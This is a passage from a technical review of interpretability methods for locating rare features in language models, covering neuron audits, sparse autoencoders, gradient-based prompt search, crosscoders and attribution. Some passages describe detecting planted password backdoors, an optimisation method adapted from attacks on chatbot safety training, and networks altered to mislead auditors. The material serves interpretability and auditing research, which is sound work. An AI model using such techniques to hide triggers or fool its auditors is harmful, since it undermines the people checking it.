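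Cammarata's account also allows for rare features that have no neuron of their own. If one neuron covers many kinds of car, the network would represent a rare car model only as a combination of broader neurons, so a complete catalogue of neurons would have no entry for it.

### The Goodfire study

The second publication, by Tigges and colleagues, contains the main experiments. Cammarata co-wrote it, so it isn't independent confirmation of the essay. Money is also at stake. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

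The study uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The experts chosen for a token together have 4,096 neurons in each layer. Tigges and colleagues measured the 2.9% rise in loss when they kept the 320 strongest activations, or 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. They also found that neurons had most of their effect on the rest of the network when their activations were in the top 3% or bottom 3% of their range.

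Next they asked how many different functions a neuron has. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later neurons used its output, then grouped firings with similar patterns into modes. Unlike sorting passages by topic, this can group passages that look unrelated but involve the neuron in the same computation. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the others, and the rest had a few. The Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode comes from this analysis.

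AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge given a description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded to every state in the Rocky Mountains, because a random passage seldom mentions any of them.

A harder test switched off a neuron, which damages the model's output, and then put the judge's predicted activations in its place to see how much of the damage they would undo. The predictions undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This result applies to strong activations, which are also the ones people can describe most precisely.

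The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This may be the study's most useful result for someone looking for rare features, because it shows that even a very large corpus can lack a neuron's strongest triggers and that an agent can sometimes find them without reading more text.

### Objections to the neuron results

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as well as on the cut-off for weak activations. Cammarata gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which an auditor could count as one job or two. In one case, the auditing tool wrongly listed several unrelated jobs for a neuron about the *Titanic* because the tool had looked only at the preceding text. The neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

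inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the 7.8% result holds for other models. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models, by between 1.4 and 6 times.

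Those shares are several times higher than 7.8%. Even for Goodfire's own model, the 7.8% figure omits a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, inneratom-ai found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. The model could stay within the same limit on loss with 12% if the neurons to keep were chosen from all of them together.

The experts' neurons may also seem more selective than they are because the router has already sorted the tokens. A neuron that receives only tokens about chemistry will seem to specialise in chemistry. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

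These results don't directly contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for one token even if every neuron had a simple explanation. But they do make the explanations harder to use, since nobody can read 286,000 of them to understand a single prediction. They also show that "weak" has no fixed meaning, because removing 92% of activations would do much more harm in some models than in others.

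### Whether weak activations hide rare features

The 2.9% rise in loss is an average, so it is compatible with the removal of a very large number of rare features. Suppose a model's loss is 2 units per token, so that a 2.9% rise is 0.058 units, and that removing a rare feature adds 10 units of loss on the one token in a billion where it matters. That is enough to move the probability of the correct token from near 1 to near 0. Each removal would add only 0.00000001 units to the average, so the model could lose 5.8 million such features before its loss rose by 2.9%.

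Weak activations may also contain some rare features. If superposition is right, a rare feature may be spread over many neurons and be strong in none of them, so keeping only the strongest activations would remove it completely. If Cammarata is right, weak activations are mostly responses to things loosely related to a neuron's main subject, as when the *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. But Cammarata's examples are common enough for an auditor to come across, so they provide little evidence about features that appear once in a billion tokens.

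Researchers can also miss rare features among a neuron's strong activations. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, a neuron that receives every token has 300 million activations in its top 3%. The coffee shop would account for about ten of them. If a researcher drew 1,000 of these strong activations at random to identify the neuron's modes, the chance of including the coffee shop would be about one in 30,000. Even a mode responsible for one strong activation in a thousand would have a 37% chance of being missed. The finding that neurons have few modes therefore applies only to their common modes.

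SAEs may also miss rare features. With 64 active latents, the GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues studied left about 11% of the variance unexplained, and that remainder could contain rare features.

A fairly simple experiment would be to collect passages about things known to be rare, keep only the strongest 7.8% of activations, and measure the loss on the tokens that depend on the rare knowledge. Weak activations would be much less of a worry if the loss rose by about 3%, as it does on ordinary text, but a 50% rise would mean that a search limited to strong activations misses much of what researchers are looking for. testingthewaters suggests other inputs for such a test, including gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and "glitch tokens", which are odd strings that make models behave strangely.

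Without that result, it makes sense to start with neurons and then add SAEs. At one cent per explanation, describing all the neuron poles in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would cost about $9,200, compared with $100,000 for ten million latents from a single SAE. Every team using the model would also have the same list of neurons. A team could save money on SAEs by explaining only the latents that fire on inputs where the neuron descriptions fail to account for the model's behavior. It would still need to find text that contains the rare feature and run the SAE on it.

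## Finding rare features with more data and larger dictionaries

The most direct way to find text that contains a rare feature is to run a very large corpus through the model and record each unit's activations. This doesn't require guessing beforehand what a unit responds to, so it can find features that no one thought to look for.

### Streaming a corpus

Storing every activation is impractical. The 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would produce about 9 petabytes of activations on a corpus of ten billion tokens, at two bytes per activation. A search tool therefore processes the corpus in batches, updates a short record for each unit, and discards the activations.

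The record is mainly a list of the unit's strongest examples, perhaps 100 of them. When a new passage activates the unit more strongly than the weakest example on the list, it replaces that example. For each example, the tool needs to store only the passage's position in the corpus and the activation, about 12 bytes, so the lists for all 917,504 neuron poles fit into 1.1 gigabytes. The tool also counts the tokens on which the unit exceeds its threshold, which gives the firing rate, and the different documents those tokens come from.

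The strongest examples may not be typical, so the tool should also sample weaker ones. It can divide each unit's activations into bands, using a first pass over perhaps ten million tokens to set the boundaries, and keep 20 random examples from each band. The usual method is reservoir sampling, which keeps the first 20 examples in a band, then accepts the $n$th with probability $20/n$ and drops one of the existing 20 at random. This gives every example in the band the same chance of being kept, even though the total number isn't known in advance. Templeton and colleagues published a similar combination for their latents, with examples from the top 20 and a larger random sample.

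With records this small, the limit is computing time, because the model still has to process every token.

Neither the list nor the bands will reliably reveal a second, rare feature that a neuron responds to. In ten billion tokens, the neuron from the earlier example would fire about 300 million times on dates and 200 times on the rare chemical. Suppose the chemical activates it about as strongly as the top 1% of dates do. The list has only 100 places, and up to three million dates could fill them instead of the chemical. Even if the tool drew 1,000 random examples from exactly that band, it would have only about a 6% chance of including the chemical.

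A tool could avoid this by keeping separate lists for different kinds of input, such as each pole's strongest example for every token in the vocabulary. The chemical would no longer compete with dates, provided its name contains a token that dates don't. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so these lists would take up to 1.4 terabytes, which is still practical. They wouldn't help find a second job that depends on the context instead of the current token.

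### Why SAE training neglects rare features

An SAE can give the chemical its own latent, but its training objective provides little reason to do so. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a decision about how to divide a fixed number of latents among features. If feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and receives $n_i$ latents, the average loss is

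$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on tokens that contain the feature. In the simplest case, that loss is 1 without a latent and a smaller number $\lambda$, the sparsity penalty, with one. A latent for feature $i$ then saves $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the best use of $N$ latents is to give one to each of the $N$ most common features.

A latent for a coffee shop that appears once in a billion tokens can lower the average loss by at most one billionth. The word "the" is about one token in 25, so an extra latent that reduced the loss on "the" by one forty-millionth would lower the average loss as much as a perfect latent for the coffee shop.

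Some common features can keep taking up extra latents in this way. Michaud and colleagues consider feature manifolds, features that vary along a curve or surface instead of being simply present or absent. A model might represent the time of day as a position on a circle. An SAE can cover the circle with four latents, or reduce its loss slightly by using 24 that each fire on a shorter arc. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

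Michaud and colleagues don't know whether dictionaries trained on real models use extra latents to subdivide common features instead of finding rarer ones. That depends on whether the gain from further subdividing a common feature falls more slowly than the gain from learning the next rarer one. In some of their tests, where the points also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping. Many latents with nearly identical decoder directions would be one warning sign in a real dictionary.

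### Concept frequency and dictionary size

Templeton and colleagues had already measured how a concept's frequency affects whether a dictionary has a latent for it. They chose 100–200 concepts with unambiguous one-word names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods). For each concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt that mentioned it and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote explanations of these latents, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept.

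A concept had about a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. All three dictionaries followed roughly the same curve when this chance was plotted against the concept's frequency times the number of live latents.

| Latents trained | Dead | Live | One over the number live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
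| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents in this dictionary for only about 60% of them.

By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens takes a dictionary with about a billion live latents, 85 times as many as the largest one had. If each feature also has to appear a fixed number of times during training, the SAE needs 85 times as much text. Training compute grows with the number of latents times the amount of text, so it would rise by a factor of about 7,000.

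The rule describes these SAEs and may not apply to Claude itself. The SAEs were trained on much the same kind of text as Claude, so when a rare concept has no latent, Claude may have had no separate feature for it, or the SAE may have failed to find one. The frequencies were also rough, because a search for "lead" also counts the verb.

### What later dictionaries changed

Researchers now know more about why latents die, and many of these deaths look avoidable. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on the protein-structure model AlphaFold3 with the same SAE settings. The cause was a large constant offset in AlphaFold3's activations. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is always near 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. A latent that starts with a weight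 of −0.01 on that entry receives a constant input of about −10, so it can't fire at first. Training can revive it by adjusting the SAE's bias to cancel the offset, but this is too slow when the offset is large.

Simon and colleagues measured the problem by $\gamma$, the size of the average activation vector divided by the size of the variation around it. If $N$ is the number of tokens sampled, the expected share of latents that start out unable to fire is

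$$\Phi(-C/\gamma), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100,000 tokens, $C$ is about 4.26. The formula gives almost no dead latents at $\gamma = 1$ but 39% at $\gamma = 15$, roughly AlphaFold3's value. More latents die in SAEs that keep only the largest entries, because the same few always win. Subtracting the average activation before training reduced the share dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. For every language model they tested, Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents.

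Another method adds a second loss that trains dead latents, which have stopped firing, to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which studies medical search, this loss cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 of 9,216 to 38. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead penalises latents more heavily the more often they fire, which gives underused ones more opportunity to fire.

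But a dictionary full of live latents can still miss rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained SAEs with the same number of latents. Feature frequencies ranged from about one example in 16 to one in 316,000. Four SAE designs each captured 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the unequal frequencies caused its failures in the first test.

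BeFOND, the method in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, is the most direct attempt to correct for frequency. Under plain gradient descent, features that fire less often get smaller updates, so if 16,384 features follow Zipf's law, the slowest direction takes at least 16,384 times as long as the fastest to make the same proportional progress. For Adam, which many SAEs use, a simplified analysis gives a minimum gap of 128 times. BeFOND rescales the updates to offset rarity. It also uses several steps to work out which latents should fire, so that a latent fires less if another already accounts for the same evidence.

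On artificial data with 16,384 features, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter better than all the other methods tested. After 1,000 updates, it did better than versions without the rescaling did after 100,000. In a test on Gemma-2-2B of how well single latents identify concepts, a BeFOND dictionary of 524,000 latents trained on about 6 million tokens matched a standard SAE trained on 8 billion. However, BeFOND's repeated steps require more computation per token.

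We can't conclude much about very rare features from the Gemma result. The test used 113 classification tasks, and a sample of 6 million tokens has only about a 0.6% chance of containing the coffee shop. Rescaling makes better use of the examples in an SAE's training text, but it can't supply missing ones.

### Putting more of the right text into training

Changing the training text can supply those examples. Suppose one token in 100,000 in San Francisco restaurant reviews refers to the coffee shop, and such reviews make up 5% of the training mix. References to the shop then rise from one token in a billion to about one in two million, well above the threshold for a dictionary with 12 million live latents. The change also inflates firing rates measured on the mix, so a researcher has to measure them again on ordinary text.

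In September 2024, Anthropic reported trying this with bioweapons, a subject for which even the dictionary of 34 million latents had few specific latents. The most relevant ones covered dangerous or illegal items in general, including bombs and drugs. After the team added synthetic text about bioweapons to the training mix, the latent most useful for recognising harmful prompts responded specifically to discussions of modifying pathogens. The team called the result preliminary and didn't report how many new latents it gained. Some latents may also respond to the style of the synthetic text instead of its subject.

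In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) developed a fuller method for training what they call specialised SAEs. They use a small sample of text on a subject to retrieve similar passages from a large corpus, then continue training an existing SAE on those passages. For physics, they expanded a sample of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million. The best simple retrieval method compared passages by meaning, using vectors from a separate model. Retrieval by shared words did worse, especially when the test text had a different format from the sample.

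With the same number of active latents, the specialised SAE preserved the model's predictions on physics text better than an SAE trained further on general text. More of the rare words in physics papers were also among the ten tokens that one of the specialised SAE's latents promoted most strongly. This is indirect evidence of coverage, because a latent can promote a word without firing reliably on the corresponding concept.

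Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether the new latents were useful. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then switched off the latents most responsible for this. Using a specialised SAE instead of an ordinary one raised accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy, and from 88.5% to 90.2% overall. Most of the advantage disappeared when they retrained the classifier after removing the latents, with worst-group accuracy at 89.0% for the ordinary SAE and 89.5% for the specialised one. Gender is not a rare concept, so the experiment mainly shows that text from the right domain gives finer control.

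The second part of the recipe replaces the average loss with a tilted loss. If $L_i$ is the SAE's ordinary loss on example $i$ in a batch of $N$, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

When $t$ is near zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average, and when $t$ is very large, it is close to the loss on the worst example. For four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, but the tilted loss is about 3.7 at $t=1$ and 4.9 at $t=10$. Even at $t=1$, the worst example gets about 95% of the weight in the next update, compared with 25% under the ordinary average.

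Adding the tilt to the specialised SAEs increased their coverage of rare physics words. It also made the explanations of their latents better at predicting which new passages would activate them. Specialised SAEs without the tilt showed no such improvement over the general one. The drawback was that many latents became broader, which makes them better suited to detecting unusual content than to controlling one specific concept.

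However, a badly reconstructed example doesn't necessarily contain a rare feature, and garbled text could get just as much weight. The tilt also only reweights examples within a batch. With batches of 4,096 tokens of ordinary text, the coffee shop would appear in about one batch in 244,000, so retrieval has to come before the tilt.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, leave the original SAE unchanged and train a small second SAE to predict the first one's errors on text from one domain. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two SAEs' outputs. The second SAE had 1,024 latents, of which about five were active on each token. The results below are for a Qwen model.

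| Text | Variance explained by the original SAE | With the second SAE added |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |

Performance on general text barely changed. By contrast, continuing to train the whole original SAE on UN debates raised the figure there to 85.0% but reduced it on general text from 71.9% to 51.5%. The second SAE was only slightly better than adding 1,024 random latents to the original and training only those. This simpler method also reached 77.4% on UN debates, though with a few more latents active per token. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training new latents on text from the right domain.

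Better reconstruction doesn't show which rare concepts a dictionary has gained. A team could find out by listing a few hundred rare items from the domain and applying Templeton and colleagues' test to each before and after the extra training. All these methods also depend on someone choosing the domain, so they wouldn't make it easier to find a hidden trigger in a subject nobody chose.

### Rare latents that aren't rare features

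Large dictionaries also contain many latents that rarely fire but don't represent rare features. Some are nearly dead, like the large group mentioned earlier, almost all of which responded to the same direction. In a February 2024 update, Anthropic noted that the decoder directions of such latents looked random, and suggested that the latents had never learned a useful direction, so training kept pushing them not to fire.

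A latent that seems dead may eventually fire by accident, so firing alone isn't good evidence that it represents something. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), latents that the usual test counted as dead still fired occasionally. A better test is to compare the latents' encoder directions and then remove each latent on the tokens where it fires. If the reconstruction gets no worse, the latent probably isn't representing anything there.

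That test can fail when one direction dominates the activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lay along a single direction. Many SAEs rebuild this direction from dozens of latents whose other effects cancel out. Removing one latent leaves some of those effects uncancelled and damages the model's output, so the latent seems important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents that seemed most important had no match in an SAE trained with a different seed, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

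In Llama-3.1-8B, these latents fire almost exclusively at the very start of a text, so they can look rare and important. Researchers can detect them by measuring how closely each decoder direction lines up with the dominant one. To fix the problem, Delisle and Tan remove that direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With this change, 73–99.5% of the top 50 latents in the affected models had a match in another run.

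Latents tied to a single document are easier to spot, because they fire only on that document or copies of it. Such a latent might represent the document's subject, a quirk of its formatting, or its exact wording. Researchers can usually tell which by running the SAE on a reworded version and on other documents about the same subject. If the latent fires only on the exact wording, they can check whether the model can continue the passage from its opening words. If it can, the model has probably memorised the passage and may well have a feature for it.

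A search that starts from a list of concepts can produce another kind of false find, because some latent will always be the closest match to a concept, even if no latent represents it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from an image model. None of the four images retrieved for the latent matched to the rare concept "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts.

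### Splitting and absorption

Other rare-looking latents are pieces of common features. In splitting, a larger dictionary divides one broad latent, such as "mathematics", into several narrow ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry". In absorption, a broad latent doesn't fire on some inputs it should cover, because narrower latents fire instead. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that doesn't fire on "short" or "small".

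Jin and colleagues prove that the usual training objectives can favour both. Suppose the model represents "short" as 3 units in a "starts with S" direction and 4 units in a perpendicular direction for the rest of the word. Two separate latents would need activations of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. A single latent for "short", pointing along the combined direction, gives the same reconstruction with an activation of only $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, so a penalty on total activation favours it. Limiting the number of active latents creates a similar incentive, as in the blue-square example.

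To test for splitting, a researcher can look for a latent in a smaller SAE that has a similar direction and fires on the same tokens. Templeton and colleagues' eleven San Francisco latents had such a parent. Their larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart nearby in the smallest dictionary, which is better evidence of a new feature. A latent produced by splitting may still correspond to a distinction the model makes, but a low firing rate is not enough to show that.

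A researcher can detect absorption by testing the broad latent on inputs that fit its explanation. For the S latent, the researcher would test words starting with S and note which ones do not activate it. If a narrow latent with a similar decoder direction fires on those words, it has probably absorbed them. The broad latent's firing rate then underestimates how often the feature occurs, which can make a common feature look rare.

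Jin and colleagues add a training penalty that increases when two latents with similar directions share a feature across a batch. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. Their theoretical guarantee depends on the broad feature being much more prominent than the narrow one, which held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked. But a real feature for one coffee shop might well point in nearly the same direction as one for coffee shops in general. The penalty could merge the two, so anyone using it to look for rare features should check that it preserves known rare latents.

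## Finding rare features with targeted search

A billion tokens of ordinary text may contain only one mention of a particular coffee shop, but a language model can write fifty reviews of it in a few minutes. Targeted searches use shortcuts like this, starting from something the searcher already has, such as a concept, a unit, a second model, a strange output or a catalogue of explanations.

### Writing text about a known concept

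A searcher who can name the concept can write passages about it and similar passages without it, then look for units that fire only on the first set. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents do this by giving each of ten agents 20 concepts to find among 131,072 latents for Gemma-2-9B-IT. For each concept, an agent could submit up to 64 texts at a time and either see which latents fired most strongly or measure latents of its choice, before naming one latent as its answer. On new texts, the most selective agent's latents fired more strongly on a passage with the concept than on one without it about 96% of the time, compared with 99% for latents picked by experts.

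Good controls mattered more than the number of texts. One agent found a latent that fired at 33 on sentences about cats, but also at 44 on "Copycat killer" and 25 on "Catalytic converter". It concluded that the latent detected the letters "cat" and rejected it. Other agents ran sensible tests but misread the results. One chose a latent for Portuguese that fired at 3.8 on Portuguese and 4.5 on English, a mistake a one-line script could have caught. Another chose a latent for clinical symptoms that fired at 70 on a medical history with no symptoms, and dismissed this as negligible.

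Tan and colleagues chose concepts for which experts already had a good latent. There may be no such latent for the coffee shop, and an agent that has to choose one will probably pick a latent for cafés in general. The controls should therefore include reviews of other coffee shops on the same street.

### Constructing inputs for a unit

Sometimes researchers have a unit but no examples of what makes it fire. In an image network, they can start from random noise and adjust the image until the unit fires strongly, using the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change to each pixel. Text is harder because tokens are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts.

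Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted a technique for attacking chatbots' safety training. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens that maximises

$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

where $f(t)$ is the unit's activation and $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. The second term penalises unnatural text, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The search has five steps:

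1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and choose eight values of $\lambda$.
2. At each position in each prompt, use the gradient to shortlist the 512 tokens most likely to raise the score.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt and change one token in each copy to one from the shortlist.
4. Run the copies through the model and keep the best one for each value of $\lambda$.
5. Repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, throw away all but one prompt to help the search escape from dead ends.

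Thompson and colleagues used EPO on a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example". They found that the misspelling "exmaple" also activates it, which would have taken a large corpus to discover. But the highest activation reached in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs with different starting prompts, so one unsuccessful run is weak evidence that a unit has no strong trigger.

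The gradient only roughly predicts the effect of swapping whole tokens. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) found that tokens near the bottom of the gradient's shortlist improved a prompt about as often as those near the top, although the top ones gave more of the large improvements. Their method first builds prompts from tokens that the model considers likely, then develops several groups of prompts separately so that one early success doesn't displace the others. It beat the older gradient method on 70% of 486 latents.

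The search is most likely to fail when a unit responds only to an exact string. If two particular tokens must appear together and neither has any effect alone, changing one token at a time shows no progress until both are in place. Llama's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token strings. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested EPO on models with planted passwords. EPO recovered one-token passwords in about 5% of attempts and never recovered longer ones.

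We also have little evidence about rare latents. In Graham and colleagues' comparison, EPO found fluent prompts that beat the strongest corpus examples for 95% of the latents, but the comparison excluded latents that fire on fewer than one token in 100,000. Running time is another limit. A run took about 80 seconds in Cardoso and colleagues' tests, so one run for each of ten million latents would take one processor about 25 years. Gradient search makes more sense for a shortlist, such as units that hardly fired in the corpus.

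A language model agent can also write inputs without using gradients. In Han, Xu and colleagues' *SAGE* (2025), the agent reads a unit's ten strongest corpus examples and proposes four explanations. It then writes a test passage for each, reads the activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. One unit in Qwen3-4B had been described as responding to English contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't".

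The agent writes readable passages and can change one detail at a time. But it has to come up with the trigger itself, as Tigges and colleagues' agents sometimes did. If the corpus examples are all about dates, it has no particular reason to try a rare chemical.

### Why the strongest input may be unrealistic

There are about $10^{61}$ possible prompts of 12 Llama tokens, and people will write almost none of them. A search for the highest activation can return any of these prompts. It may put several triggers in one prompt, as when EPO found that "i.e. for example" activated the Pythia neuron more strongly than either phrase alone. Because of superposition, it may also combine many unrelated features that each raise the activation slightly.

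Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked whether an image network processes synthetic images in the same way as real ones. They made a synthetic image for each class, such as cats, and compared its activations with those for real photographs. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the activations for the synthetic cat were about as similar to those for photographs of other things as to those for photographs of cats. The researchers also modified a network so that its synthetic images showed whatever they chose, which a developer could do to mislead an auditor. The modified network's accuracy on real images fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

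Real examples can be more informative than synthetic ones even when nobody has tampered with the network. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, a paper from 2020, reports that synthetic images helped people predict which images would strongly activate a unit, but real images helped more.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic inputs to explore, not to confirm an explanation. A searcher who finds that "exmaple" activates a neuron can look the string up in a corpus, put it into ordinary sentences, and see whether the neuron still fires. An unnatural trigger that fails this test is still worth keeping, because an attacker could type it on purpose even if nobody types it by accident.

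### Comparing datasets or models

Comparison is useful when the searcher can't name the concept but knows where it might make a difference. For example, they could run harmful and harmless requests through one model and rank its units by how differently they fire on the two sets.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, automate this kind of search. Their tool records every latent's activation on each prompt and tests statistically whether the activations tend to be higher in one group of prompts. It corrects for the number of latents tested and drops those whose activations differ only slightly between groups. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them. The tool found latents for five language families, Python code, mathematical notation and harmful content.

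This only works if the feature is fairly common in one of the groups. With 500 prompts per group and a dictionary of 131,072 latents, a latent that never fires in one group would have to fire on about 22 prompts in the other to pass a strict correction for multiple comparisons on its own. The groups may also differ in irrelevant ways. If all the harmful prompts are questions and all the harmless ones are statements, the highest-ranked unit may respond to question marks.

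Comparing two models on the same text can show what training changed. A fine-tuned copy has the same neurons in the same places as the original, so a searcher can compare them one by one. Models with different architectures need a shared dictionary, called a crosscoder. This is an SAE that takes both models' activations on a passage, computes one set of latents, and uses it to rebuild the activations of each model. Latent $i$ therefore has two decoder directions, $d_i^A$ for model A and $d_i^B$ for model B. Their relative lengths show which model the latent belongs to:

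$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the latent, while a value near 1 means that only model A does.

Ordinary crosscoder training favours shared latents, because they reduce the error for both of the models being compared. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved some latents for each model alone. They had a language model explain the latents, picked out those that sounded concerning, and strengthened or weakened them to see how the model's behaviour changed. In GPT-OSS-20B they found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material, which they hadn't known to look for. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

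Most latents exclusive to one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. A broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in Qwen3-8B in every run, but narrower ones, for subjects such as Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared only in some. Jiralerspong and Bricken also had difficulty comparing models with their fine-tuned versions. To address this, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, gave more weight to directions that change between the two models, and reported good results on ten models with planted behaviours.

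Crosscoders need examples just as SAEs do. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs on 100 million pairs of activations, and that much text has only about a 10% chance of mentioning the coffee shop. If the training change affects only prompts with a rare trigger, the comparison will miss it unless someone includes such prompts.

### Tracing back from a strange output

When a model misbehaves, the feature responsible is probably active, so a searcher who has seen the misbehavior can look for the feature in that example, however rarely it fires elsewhere. Attribution estimates how much each unit contributed to the output.

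The searcher first reruns the exact prompt, finds the token where the answer went wrong, and chooses a normal token to compare it with. Let $D$ be the strange token's logit (the score that the model turns into a probability) minus the normal token's. Neuron $k$ adds $h_k v_k$ to the residual stream, so its approximate contribution is

$$c_k = h_k\,(v_k \cdot \nabla_r D)$$

where $\nabla_r D$ is the gradient of $D$ with respect to the stream just after that neuron's layer. If the neuron's activation is 4 and each unit of activation raises $D$ by 0.5, its contribution is 2. That makes the strange token about seven times as likely relative to the normal one. One forward pass and one backward pass give estimates for every neuron. The searcher can then repeat the calculation for the top neurons to find out what activated them.

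The same approach works with learned features. Peng and colleagues describe how researchers traced a model writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, and the line ended in "rabbit". Changing these latents confirmed that they were part of the plan for the second line. In another case, the model added 36 and 59. One latent represented a final digit of 5, another represented adding roughly 40 and 50, and together they led to 95.

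Attribution can rank neurons wrongly because it assumes that a change's effect grows in proportion to its size. Removing a neuron completely may have a smaller effect than predicted if later layers compensate, or a larger one if several neurons depend on each other. The list can also be very long: inneratom-ai found that a large Gemma model needed about 286,000 neurons per token. Even a neuron near the top may be hard to interpret if its activation is too weak for its description to cover.

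### Searching stored explanations

If every unit already has an explanation, the quickest search is through the explanations. A separate model turns each explanation into a vector, so that explanations with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same for the searcher's query, such as "San Francisco cafés", and the search returns the units whose explanations match most closely. The searcher then has to check those units on real text. Choi and colleagues' database makes this possible for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Building it cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron, but each search afterwards costs almost nothing.

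Mistakes in the database carry over into the search results. Choi and colleagues found neurons with Bible-related descriptions that were active on unrelated text. A search for "John" would also miss the neuron that adds that name to the model's predictions, but attribution from the output "John" could find it.

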